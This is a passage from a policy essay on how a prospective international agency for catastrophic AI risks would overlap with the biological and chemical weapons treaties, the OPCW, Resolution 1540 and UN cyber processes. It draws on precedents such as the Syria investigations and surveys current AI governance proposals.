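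| Policy coordination | Either | Separate trade agreements eventually merged into the WTO, but only after decades |

Participation is already a practical question because the BWC and Global Mechanism meetings of December 2026 fell in the same week. A large foreign ministry can staff both, but a small one may have a single official who follows disarmament and cyber policy. An AI agency would add a third set of meetings.

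Limiting an agency to catastrophic risks helps less than it might seem. It removes disputes about copyright and jobs, but countries would still have to accept inspections of their frontier developers, which is a deep commitment. The agency would also most need the participation of the countries with the most to inspect.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, and suggested high-risk applications, including AI-enabled cyberwarfare and very advanced AI, as one possible set. This gives qualified support to the bounded-domain claim. They also warned that a badly designed body could be worse than fragmentation, because it would hinder better attempts.

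In the meantime, Cihon and colleagues recommended monitoring whether the existing bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies take steps to work together, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. Six years later, the rules of the biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber regimes seldom contradict one another on AI, mostly because they hardly mention it. The organisations cooperate only to a limited extent, and they have done poorly at filling gaps. Cihon and colleagues listed very advanced AI as a problem that international law did not clearly cover, and no treaty body has taken it on since.

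### Ricin and saxitoxin: two treaties and one inspectorate

The oldest overlap among these regimes concerns toxins, the poisons that living things make. The BWC and the CWC's general purpose criterion both cover all toxins. Schedule 1 of the CWC also lists ricin, which comes from castor beans, and saxitoxin, which can build up in shellfish. The CWC's negotiators handled the overlap with Article XIII, a savings clause under which nothing in the treaty weakens a member's duties under the BWC.

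But the clause does not assign the work to anyone. OPCW inspectors can check declared production of ricin and saxitoxin. Botulinum toxin is far more poisonous than either, but it is not on the CWC's schedules, so the OPCW does not routinely inspect for it, and the BWC has no inspectors. Members of each treaty can treat most toxins as mainly the other treaty's responsibility.

Governments that want an answer tend to choose a regime with an institution that can provide one. The five European governments in the Navalny case could have used either the BWC or the CWC, because both cover toxins such as epibatidine. They sent their request to Russia under the CWC, which sets a deadline for the reply and has a standing council that can follow it up. This forum shopping was harmless because the two treaties' rules do not conflict on poisoning people.

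Laboratories have recently begun to close part of the gap. In the first trial, held more than 25 years after the CWC took effect, 28 laboratories tried to identify saxitoxin in prepared samples, and 23 achieved the maximum score (OPCW, 2026). A second trial, on ricin, began in August 2025 with 26 laboratories. The organisers matched the guidelines and scoring to those of laboratories that work with the UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged use of chemical and biological weapons, so that both systems can rely on comparable results.

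### Syria: shared investigators, then a veto

The Secretary-General's mechanism has no standing inspectorate and borrows experts and laboratories when it needs them. UN investigators had last used it in 1992, in Mozambique and Azerbaijan, according to UNODA's *Past UNSGM Investigations*. In March 2013 Syria's government asked the UN to investigate an alleged chemical attack. Syria had not yet joined the CWC, so the OPCW could not lead. Under the treaty's Verification Annex, when an alleged attack involves a non-member, the OPCW must cooperate closely with the Secretary-General and, if asked, put its resources at the UN's disposal.

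The UN led the mission under Åke Sellström, a Swedish scientist. Scott Cairns headed the OPCW team and Maurizio Barbeschi headed the World Health Organization (WHO) team, and all three signed the final report that the United Nations (2013) published in December. OPCW-designated laboratories in five European countries gave technical assistance. The mission followed the UN's guidelines, along with OPCW procedures that the two organisations had selected in advance in a supplement to their cooperation agreement. UNODA records a similar memorandum between the UN and WHO.

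The shared expertise worked well, but getting access to Syria took about five months because the Syrian government and the UN disagreed over which sites the team could visit. The inspectors were in Damascus on 21 August when rockets carrying sarin hit the suburb of Ghouta. They reached the area within a week and reported on 16 September. Their mandate allowed them to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use* describes a lessons-learned review that the Secretary-General later ordered to make the mechanism better prepared for the next case.

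Syria then joined the CWC, and the UN and the OPCW set up a second joint body, the OPCW-UN Joint Mission, to remove the country's chemical weapons. The OPCW supplied the technical knowledge, and the UN handled security and logistics during a civil war. Two mortars had landed close to the advance team's hotel hours before the team arrived, according to a letter from the United Nations (2013). The mission ran from October 2013 to September 2014 and credits itself with the timely elimination of the Syrian programme.

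That was true only of what Syria had declared, and the OPCW has consistently reported that the original declaration was neither accurate nor complete. After the Assad government fell, inspectors found more that Syria had not declared. In January 2026 they travelled to a site near Aleppo to assess 75 undeclared cylinders, but Syrian officials told them that the cylinders had been removed a month earlier and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. The joint mission could remove declared weapons quickly, but it could not force the government to declare everything it had.

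Until August 2015, nobody had a mandate to name those behind the chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW's fact-finding team could determine only whether an attack had happened. That month the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible. Security Council Report's *January 2018 Monthly Forecast* (2017) calls this a rare example of Council action on Syria and attributes it largely to negotiations between the United States and Russia.

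The mechanism's mandate lasted a year at a time, and the Council renewed it in 2016. By late 2017 the investigators had blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Sheikhoun. Russia rejected the findings and demanded major changes to how the investigators worked, as the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* reports. It vetoed an extension on 24 October, when 11 of the Council's 15 members voted in favour, and another on 16 November. Japan then proposed a 30-day extension so that talks could continue. Russia vetoed that too, on the day the mandate expired, according to UN News' *Security Council fails at fresh attempt to renew panel investigating chemical weapons*.

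The OPCW's later work in Syria is good evidence for the value of backup. In 2018 the OPCW decided to identify attackers there, and no single member could veto the decision. By January 2026 its investigators had issued four reports that blamed Syria's armed forces and one that blamed Islamic State. Syria first accepted the investigators' mandate in February 2025, under its new authorities.

But the backup was slow and incomplete. The first of these reports came out in April 2020, almost 29 months after the joint mechanism expired. The OPCW could name the guilty party but had little power to punish it. It suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but stricter measures failed in the Security Council because Russia backed Syria (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*).

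### Resolution 1540: one duty across three weapons regimes

Security Council Resolution 1540, which aims to keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from non-state actors, deliberately overlaps with the regimes for those weapons and also binds countries that never joined the treaties. The Council included a savings clause so that the resolution does not alter members' rights and duties under the NPT, the BWC or the CWC, or the responsibilities of the IAEA and the OPCW.

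The resolution and the CWC both require governments to pass laws against private chemical weapons work, and a country can meet much of both duties with one law. OPCW staff therefore work with the experts who support the resolution's committee on legislation, chemical security and border controls. In 2025, for example, they spoke at workshops for Cambodia and Panama on national plans for implementing the resolution.

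According to the OPCW, 131 of its 193 members have laws covering all the CWC's initial measures, 36 have laws covering only some of them, and 26 have reported no legislation or not reported at all. Nearly a third of CWC members therefore fall short of the basic legal standard, more than two decades after the UN Security Council made such controls compulsory. Having a duty under both the CWC and the Council's decision does little to help a government that lacks the lawyers to draft the legislation.

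The Security Council could in principle follow this precedent and require every country to regulate frontier AI developers, which would avoid the need to negotiate a treaty. But any permanent member could veto the resolution, including the United States and China, which host most of those developers, and smaller states would need help to comply.

Cooperation between the biological and chemical bodies is more recent. In May 2026 the OPCW and the BWC's support unit held a workshop near The Hague on policy and diplomacy for scientists. It covered research with both peaceful and hostile uses, the growing overlap between chemistry and biology, and toxins. The OPCW's *Contribution to the Report of the Secretary-General to the 81st Session* describes the workshop as the first event the two had organised jointly. The support unit had existed for almost 20 years by then. Such workshops cost little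 and help officials learn whom to contact, but they don't give anyone new powers.

### A hypothetical model that falls under three regimes

In a hypothetical case, an American developer is testing a new model due for release on day 60. On day 0, the evaluators conclude that the model gives trained people substantial help with modifying pathogens and making toxic chemicals, and that it can break into a defended test network without human direction. Nobody has misused it, and no government has asked for weapons work.

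The company could lawfully tell almost anyone its general conclusion, and neither the BWC nor the CWC prevents it from writing to the treaty's secretariat. Sending the evidence is harder because American export controls cover some technology for making dangerous pathogens, toxins and chemical precursors, so the company might need a licence to send test transcripts to Geneva or The Hague. If a government laboratory had helped with the tests, part of the result could also be classified. The OPCW has strict rules for protecting information that its member states mark as confidential, but those rules were not designed for unsolicited files from an AI company.

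Details of any unknown software flaws the model found should go only to the software's maintainers. Biologists would therefore see the biological results, chemists the chemical ones and maintainers the flaws. The most important fact for a release decision is that one model has all three capabilities, but no treaty secretariat is responsible for receiving that information.

AI law would not necessarily produce an early warning. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law defines these incidents as events such as actual harm or a loss of control that injures someone, so a worrying test result before release would usually not count. Developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so it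 might arrive a month after release. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should generally submit a report on a model by the time it goes on sale.

Apart from the company itself, very few bodies could stop the release. California can seek penalties if a developer breaks its own published safety framework, but SB 53 gives the state no general power to block a model. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. The OPCW, the BWC's members and the Global Mechanism have no comparable power anywhere.

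Suppose, generously, that another government learns everything on day 0 and starts every available procedure at once.

| Route | Time limits in the rules | Position on day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| CWC, Article IX: one member asks another for clarification | 10 days to answer | Washington has replied |
| CWC, Article IX: a member asks through the Executive Council | The Director-General forwards the request within 24 hours; the other state has 10 days to answer | If doubts remain, the member may ask for a special conference, or earlier if it considers the matter urgent |
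| CWC, Article IX and Verification Annex: challenge inspection | At least 12 hours' notice; access within 108 hours of arrival; up to 84 hours on site; final report within 30 days | The report has been ready since about day 39, if the inspection went ahead |
| BWC, Article V: consultative meeting, under procedures agreed in 1991 | Informal meeting within 30 days, formal meeting within 60 | The formal meeting opens |
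| BWC, Article VI: complaint to the Security Council | None | Any permanent member can block an investigation |
| Global Mechanism | One full meeting a year in most years, with decisions by consensus | The next meeting may be most of a year away |

A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is the fastest procedure and could finish in time, but it is the least suited to a company that finds a danger in its own product. The Executive Council can reject a request by a three-quarters vote if the request is clearly beyond the scope of the convention, and a company with no hostile purpose has not made a chemical weapon. Many members would vote to reject the request, and the United States would have good legal grounds to ask them to.

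The BWC's deadlines are realistic. Russia requested a consultative meeting about laboratories in Ukraine on 29 June 2022, and the formal meeting opened 58 days later, on 26 August. It ended without agreement. In the hypothetical case, the meeting in Geneva would open as the model went on sale, and the diplomats there, too, would have to establish which treaty duty was in question.

The older bodies' calendars look more adequate if the deadline is the arrival of an equivalent model that anyone can download. If Epoch AI's estimate for hacking holds, that would happen six or seven months after the original model's release, roughly between day 240 and day 270. By then, the OPCW's Executive Council would normally have met at least twice. National authorities could warn chemical suppliers about particular purchases, DNA manufacturers could update their screening, and software companies could repair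 flaws, but only after someone told them what the evaluation had found.

### Tools that would shorten the delay

A common incident report would help most in the hypothetical case. There is a precedent in the convention that governments adopted within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which requires a state to notify the IAEA and affected countries of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders. Wasil points to the IAEA's emergency centre as a possible template for AI. A first notice about an AI model could be one page listing the kinds of danger, the evaluators' confidence, the safeguards and the planned release date, without any technical instructions. Cleared specialists could receive the relevant details separately. The developer's home government could send this notice to every body on day 1, but governments would have to agree that a test result is enough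 to trigger it.

Liaison agreements would settle in advance who may receive those details and how they must protect them. The UN's arrangements with the OPCW and WHO are the best precedent, because officials had worked out procedures before they needed them in Syria. An AI agency would need agreements with the OPCW and the BWC's support unit, and probably with national laboratories. The agreements should cover practical matters such as secure computers, staff clearances and whose confidentiality rules apply. Without them, the agency's lawyers would have to negotiate these points during the 60 days before release.

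Shared scientific panels are better suited to developing methods than to handling emergencies. Experts from the chemical, biological and AI bodies could agree on one baseline for measuring uplift and on how to test a model that combines several skills, much as the toxin laboratories agreed on common scoring. But a panel that includes many nationalities and publishes its findings is a poor place to examine an unreleased model. The BWC also does not yet have a scientific mechanism.

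Finally, the organisations need to settle who leads. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for such bodies, asks whether a new institution could coordinate the AI work of many existing ones instead of absorbing it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects some fragmentation to remain. A workable rule could be to assign the lead according to where the danger lies. The AI agency would lead while the danger was in the model. If evidence emerged that a government was seeking precursors for a nerve agent, the OPCW would take over and the agency would assist, as the OPCW assisted the UN in 2013. During a cyberattack, national emergency teams would lead.

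The Joint Investigative Mechanism's mandate expired unless the Security Council renewed it, so a single veto was enough to close it. An AI agency is likely to reach conclusions that embarrass at least one powerful member, so its founders could also protect it by letting its mandate continue unless a large majority votes to end it.

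## What current proposals do about the overlap

People who design new institutions for frontier AI often cite the IAEA and the OPCW, but mostly as models to copy. They write much less about how a new body would work alongside the old ones. The designs range from an agency that would control chip imports to a few extra working groups inside the UN. Governments have so far accepted little beyond discussion and voluntary promises.

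### An agency modelled on the inspectorates

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Oxford and elsewhere, is the best-known early set of options and describes four possible bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, an Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would give researchers computing power and models to study. The Governance Organisation is closest to the AI agency that the bounded-domain claim supports.

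In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, technology policy researcher Ryan Nabil objects that this list pays too little attention to the differences between arms control, human rights and trade, and thinks each needs its own institutions. This matters for overlap because separating standard-setting from research doesn't settle whether the AI body or the BWC's members should set the standard for a model that can redesign viruses.

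Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, works out the agency model in more detail. Like the IAEA, an International AI Agency would promote research and share the benefits of AI while also developing safeguards and monitoring compliance with them. National regulators would oversee AI companies, and the agency would certify the regulators. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar countries without certified regulation from importing the most advanced AI chips.

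The agency would grow in five phases. National AI safety institutes would run the first evaluations, governments would develop the institutes' international network, and AI summits would agree on safeguards. Monitoring would come next, followed by trial inspections of data centres. None of these phases is an agreement with the OPCW, the BWC's members or the UN cyber process, although Belfield names cyber and biological weapons among the main reasons for regulating frontier AI. Belfield cites the OPCW as an example of rigorous inspection and uses the Nuclear Suppliers Group to compare supply chains. Each dual-use item on the group's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

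The import rule resembles one in the CWC. Since 2000, the treaty has forbidden its members to trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it, which gives chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join. Access to AI chips would be a stronger incentive for most countries. It would be weakest for the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and for China, which is building its own industry. Those two countries also have most of the developers the agency would want to inspect.

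An agency would need penalties as well as incentives. If a developer could gain $1 billion by breaking a rule and inspectors caught one offender in ten, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. The developer or its government might leave rather than accept a fine that large. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models this conflict between getting companies to join and getting them to obey. In its worked example, low fines, poor detection and the limited value of membership cause problems before excessive fines do.

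### What inspectors could measure

Steven Koonin of the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, doubts that the older regimes are much of a guide. Koonin (2026) considers it broadly feasible for countries to regulate how people use AI within their borders, but thinks enforcing limits on frontier development is fundamentally different because compliance is hard to verify.

Monitoring computing power is a partial answer. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors could measure operations per second, memory and the connections between devices, and that few companies have enough computing hardware to train frontier models. It also warns that some countries already restrict exports of this hardware, so a scheme based on chips would face the dispute over those restrictions.

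Belfield's plan relies heavily on the same idea, and Belfield acknowledges that the proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites. Algorithms have since improved a great deal, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than California's threshold. A chip registry could still be useful, because companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, but it would be a poor way to decide which models are dangerous.

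Inspectors also can't learn from counting chips whether a model can plan the synthesis of a nerve agent. The agency would need chemists to find that out, and probably the OPCW's help. A hardware-based plan can postpone the question of overlap for several phases, but only until somebody has to interpret a test.

### Networks of national institutes

Other proposals build on the national institutes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that would require strict oversight above a computing threshold. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models and of each company's information security and internal governance. The network could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

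Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit, the AI safety institutes already have staff who test models. But they are national bodies, and an American institute seems unlikely to let foreign colleagues halt an American company's training run. Belfield's 2024 list of the network's members includes the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and several other allies, but not China, which had then only committed to creating an institute.

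*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, from the National University of Singapore, proposes an agency with less power. The agency would maintain a shared evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build up their regulators, and give them a trusted place to exchange information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. It too would start from the network of institutes, which has dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

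An agency of this kind could easily coexist with the weapons regimes because it would not take over any of their functions. It could pass a developer's warning to the OPCW or to national cyber agencies if its members agreed in advance on who may receive what information, but it could not make the developer wait.

In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, published in TIME, Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü (2026) also support stronger institutions. They argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Üzümcü headed the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, when it helped remove Syria's declared chemical weapons. Robinson, a former president of Ireland, had earlier chaired The Elders, a group of former leaders, when it called for an AI architecture that drew on the NPT and the IAEA. The precedents in the article make a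 good case that rivals can cooperate against a common danger, but they don't settle which organisation should act when the danger is an AI model and the possible weapon is chemical.

### A convention to which states add protocols

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and regular meetings. States then negotiate protocols, which are more detailed agreements that bind only the states that join them. The 1985 Vienna Convention required little specific action to protect the ozone layer, but the Montreal Protocol followed two years later with limits on particular chemicals.

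In 2024 Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges. It would commit governments to sharing AI's benefits, reducing global risks and making legitimate joint decisions about the technology. Protocols would deal with particular problems, so verification would depend on what states put into them, and nobody would have inspection powers when the convention itself took effect.

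This design leaves the most room to divide the work sensibly. A protocol on chemistry could name the OPCW as adviser on test questions, and one on cyberattacks could provide for software flaws to be reported directly to the maintainers. Negotiators could draft each protocol with experts in its field. They would still have to decide who rules on a model that falls under several protocols.

States may sign the convention but never agree on the protocol that matters. Members of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has the same structure, added a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1995, but their expert talks on autonomous weapons have gone on since 2017 without producing a protocol. The second stage can be quick, as it was for ozone, but governments then faced a narrower problem, and the main producers were developing substitutes for the chemicals they had to give up.

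### More work for existing bodies

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect several institutions, rather than one, to govern AI. These would share four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, spreading benefits, and protecting collective security. The last includes responding to destabilising uses of AI by governments or private groups, and preparing for existential risks from systems with human-level or greater abilities. Some functions may need new bodies, but Klein and Patrick expect governments more often to extend existing mandates and give existing staff the necessary expertise.

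That would make the OPCW, the IAEA and the UN cyber process parts of the solution, each with its own rules on verification. Membership could also vary. A small group with advanced AI could work on testing methods, while a larger group discussed access for poorer countries. Governments could start with non-binding agreements while treaties were still out of reach.

Klein and Patrick acknowledge that such a system can leave gaps and repeat work. They cite cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among major powers has produced extreme fragmentation there. They propose that countries negotiate shared principles at the outset and include rivals where possible, as Britain did when it invited China to the Bletchley summit. Shared principles would help the bodies avoid contradicting one another but would do less to get a worrying test result to the right people, which requires a named office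 and a duty to report.

Nabil prefers to keep the work inside existing UN agencies, at least for now. Expert working groups would identify where the UN has an advantage, and agencies would start AI projects, mostly voluntary, in their own fields. The International Telecommunication Union, for example, could do more on technical standards. Nabil accepts that some problems may eventually need a specialised body. Nabil's essay does not mention the BWC, the OPCW or the UN cyber process, and it proposes no new verification powers.

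Much of Nabil's case is against a global agency "without a specific mandate". The bounded-domain claim answers that objection, since an agency for catastrophic risks would not have to deal with surveillance, development and weapons all at once. But Nabil also argues that the American, Russian and Chinese governments broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is harmful, while experts still dispute how serious the long-term risks from AI are. This objection applies to an agency with a narrow mandate too. Nabil notes that even on a subject as specific as autonomous weapons, a mild non-binding resolution in 2023 drew five votes against, including India's and Russia's, and eight abstentions.

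Nabil advises the UN to begin with non-military AI because major powers disagree less about it. That would be a sound way to build trust, but it would leave the bodies that deal with weapons until last. Those bodies need not wait, as the OPCW showed when it set up its own working group on AI under its existing mandate.

### Arms control before the crisis

Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) presents an initiative to act before choices made now limit what can be done later. Its organisers want governments, AI companies, security experts and researchers concerned with human survival to shape the technology together. Early work for the weapons regimes could be as modest as agreeing with AI companies on a form for warnings.

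Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole approach in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They note that AI may greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States, China and others are investing so much in it. They argue that a country that accepted limits while a rival cheated could lose a lasting advantage.

Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly take the opposite view in a two-part article for the legal website Just Security. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that mutual restraint is rational for both the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) argues that companies' development and release of frontier models can be constrained in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit.

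The two parts depend on each other. In a simple game, each government most prefers to race while the other holds back, and fears the reverse. Both may still prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but only if each can detect cheating early enough to respond. Restraint is risky if a secret training run takes three months and inspectors need six to find it, but cheating gains little if they can find it in two weeks. The disagreement with Dodge and Hochberg is therefore partly about inspection, and finding a training run a month sooner could matter more than the wording of a treaty.

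Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. The quick agreement on nuclear accident warnings after Chernobyl fits that prediction. But an agreement on how an AI agency, the OPCW and several intelligence services should exchange secrets is much harder to write in a hurry than a convention on notification, so there is a practical case for drafting it in advance.

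| Proposal | Mandate | What it would build on | Who would check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Safeguards for frontier AI, and shared benefits | AI institutes, summits and chip export controls | National regulators, with an international agency above them |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Oversight above a computing threshold | AI safety institutes | The institutes' network, with power to pause development |
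| NUS | Standards, evidence and exchange of information | AI institutes | The agency would support monitoring but not license every model |
| CIGI | Benefits, global risks and joint decisions | The framework conventions on the environment | Whoever later protocols appoint |
| Carnegie Endowment | Four functions, including collective security | Existing bodies with wider mandates, and some new ones | Different bodies for different subjects |
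| Nabil | Projects in each UN agency's own field | UN agencies | Nobody; mostly voluntary measures |

The three proposals that describe testing in the most detail all start from AI institutes. This is reasonable because the institutes know how to examine a model, but it means that links to biological, chemical and nuclear expertise would have to come through national governments unless the founders added them.

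### Washington's objection and Beijing's offer

The United States has rejected the premise of most of these designs. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government opposed "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China endorsed multilateral oversight at the same meeting. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already directed agencies to promote American AI abroad and counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

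Kratsios objects to central authority, so his objection applies most strongly to an agency that could certify regulators or pause training. It applies less to governments exchanging warnings or to the OPCW updating its own methods. The United States helped pay for the OPCW's working group on AI. It may therefore support a proposal to extend an existing treaty body's technical work, even if it would not support a new agency, as long as the proposal is not described as governing AI.

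China's support is also more limited than it sounds. In July 2026, Xi Jinping gave a speech on building a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance, and at the UN cyber talks that month, Chinese diplomats proposed a system for testing large models. Neither the speech nor the proposal gave foreign inspectors permission to enter Chinese laboratories. A government can sincerely support a UN body in which it has an equal vote but refuse to give that body access to its best models.

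### The UN's civilian track

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 and confined both to the non-military domain. Any country can take part in the dialogue, and the panel's reports give delegates a common set of facts. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, argues that governments already have the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks.

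The restriction clearly excludes autonomous weapons, military intelligence, and AI in nuclear command. It is much less clear whether it excludes a commercial model that could help a terrorist make a toxin. The model, its developer and, at least in law, the terrorist are all civilian, but the subject is a weapon. A panel that interpreted its limits strictly might avoid studying such models, although the risk they pose is one of the main reasons for having a catastrophic-risk agency.

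The UN also discusses AI in places without this restriction, such as the Security Council, which has heard from companies as well as diplomats. EconoTimes reports that in November 2026 Microsoft's Frederick Humphries told the Council that the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack was now under 24 hours.

Even the civilian track has become contentious. Russia introduced a draft resolution in the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions. The draft would support the existing panel and dialogue and affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development. The committee approved it in November, but according to EconoTimes, 104 of the 183 countries that took part opposed it or abstained.

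Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the text departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before its substantive discussions had begun. The United States thought the text favoured particular technologies. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. These reasons had little to do with whether AI is dangerous. Russia replied that the draft created no duplicate processes. Mexico voted in favour but wanted countries to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and dialogue.

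Overlap has already caused conflict between UN discussions that have no inspectors or binding powers. Zambia's abstention suggests that the cost affects poorer countries first, since it cited the lack of secured funding for them to participate properly in the second global dialogue. An AI agency that added more meetings would need to pay for these countries to participate if it wanted their support.

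### A year for a framework, and a call without limits

In the same week, António Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the framework for most of that year. A year could be enough to create a system of warnings or a list of shared principles, but it is very little time to set up inspections, judging by the BWC, whose members have spent four years on recommendations.

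Smaller groups can move faster. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

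Companies sign the Paris Call themselves, which gives it one advantage over the weapons treaties. Its alerts could become the common incident report that the existing bodies lack if signatories included dangerous test results and sent the alerts to chemical and biological specialists as well as to other AI companies. Currently, nobody has the authority to overrule a signatory that decides outside testing was not appropriate.

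### Where a civilian mandate would stop

If governments create an agency, it will most likely be a civilian one. It would probably cover private developers and the people who misuse their products, but it would not cover the governments with the most money and expertise to build weapons.

| Situation | What a civilian AI agency could do | What else applies |
|---|---|---|
| A company's model helps a student make a toxin | Require tests and safeguards, probably through the national regulator | National criminal laws under the BWC and CWC |
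| A defence ministry retrains a downloaded model to design pathogens for weapons | Nothing | Article I of the BWC, which has no inspectors |
| An army uses a model to design a nerve agent for war | Nothing | The CWC, with challenge inspections if another member asks |
| A nuclear command uses a commercial model to analyse warnings | Test the commercial version | Political promises of human control |
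| An intelligence agency uses a model to attack a foreign power grid | Nothing, beyond tests before the model's release | Voluntary UN norms and disputed international law |

The nerve-agent case is the only one in which an international inspector could demand entry to a military site. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes no exception for armed forces because its members gave up chemical weapons altogether. They have not given up any comparable military use of AI, so an AI agency could hardly copy that rule.

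The IAEA offers a precedent for the opposite arrangement. Under its standard agreement, a country without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel. The country must first agree on arrangements with the IAEA and must keep the agency informed of the total amount withdrawn. Inspectors therefore know how much material is outside safeguards, but not exactly how it is being used.

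An AI agency could treat military data centres similarly, by counting the chips without looking at the work. The exempt amount would have to be small to be safe. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40 per cent of that capacity. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a run at California's threshold would need:

*10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips*

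Armed forces with large AI programmes would want far more than that. A government could also make a commercial project military by giving the developer a defence contract.

Testing the civilian model on which each military model is based would limit the damage, but it would not cover a model that a defence ministry trained secretly from scratch. Other governments would depend on their own intelligence services and the older treaties to deal with such a model.
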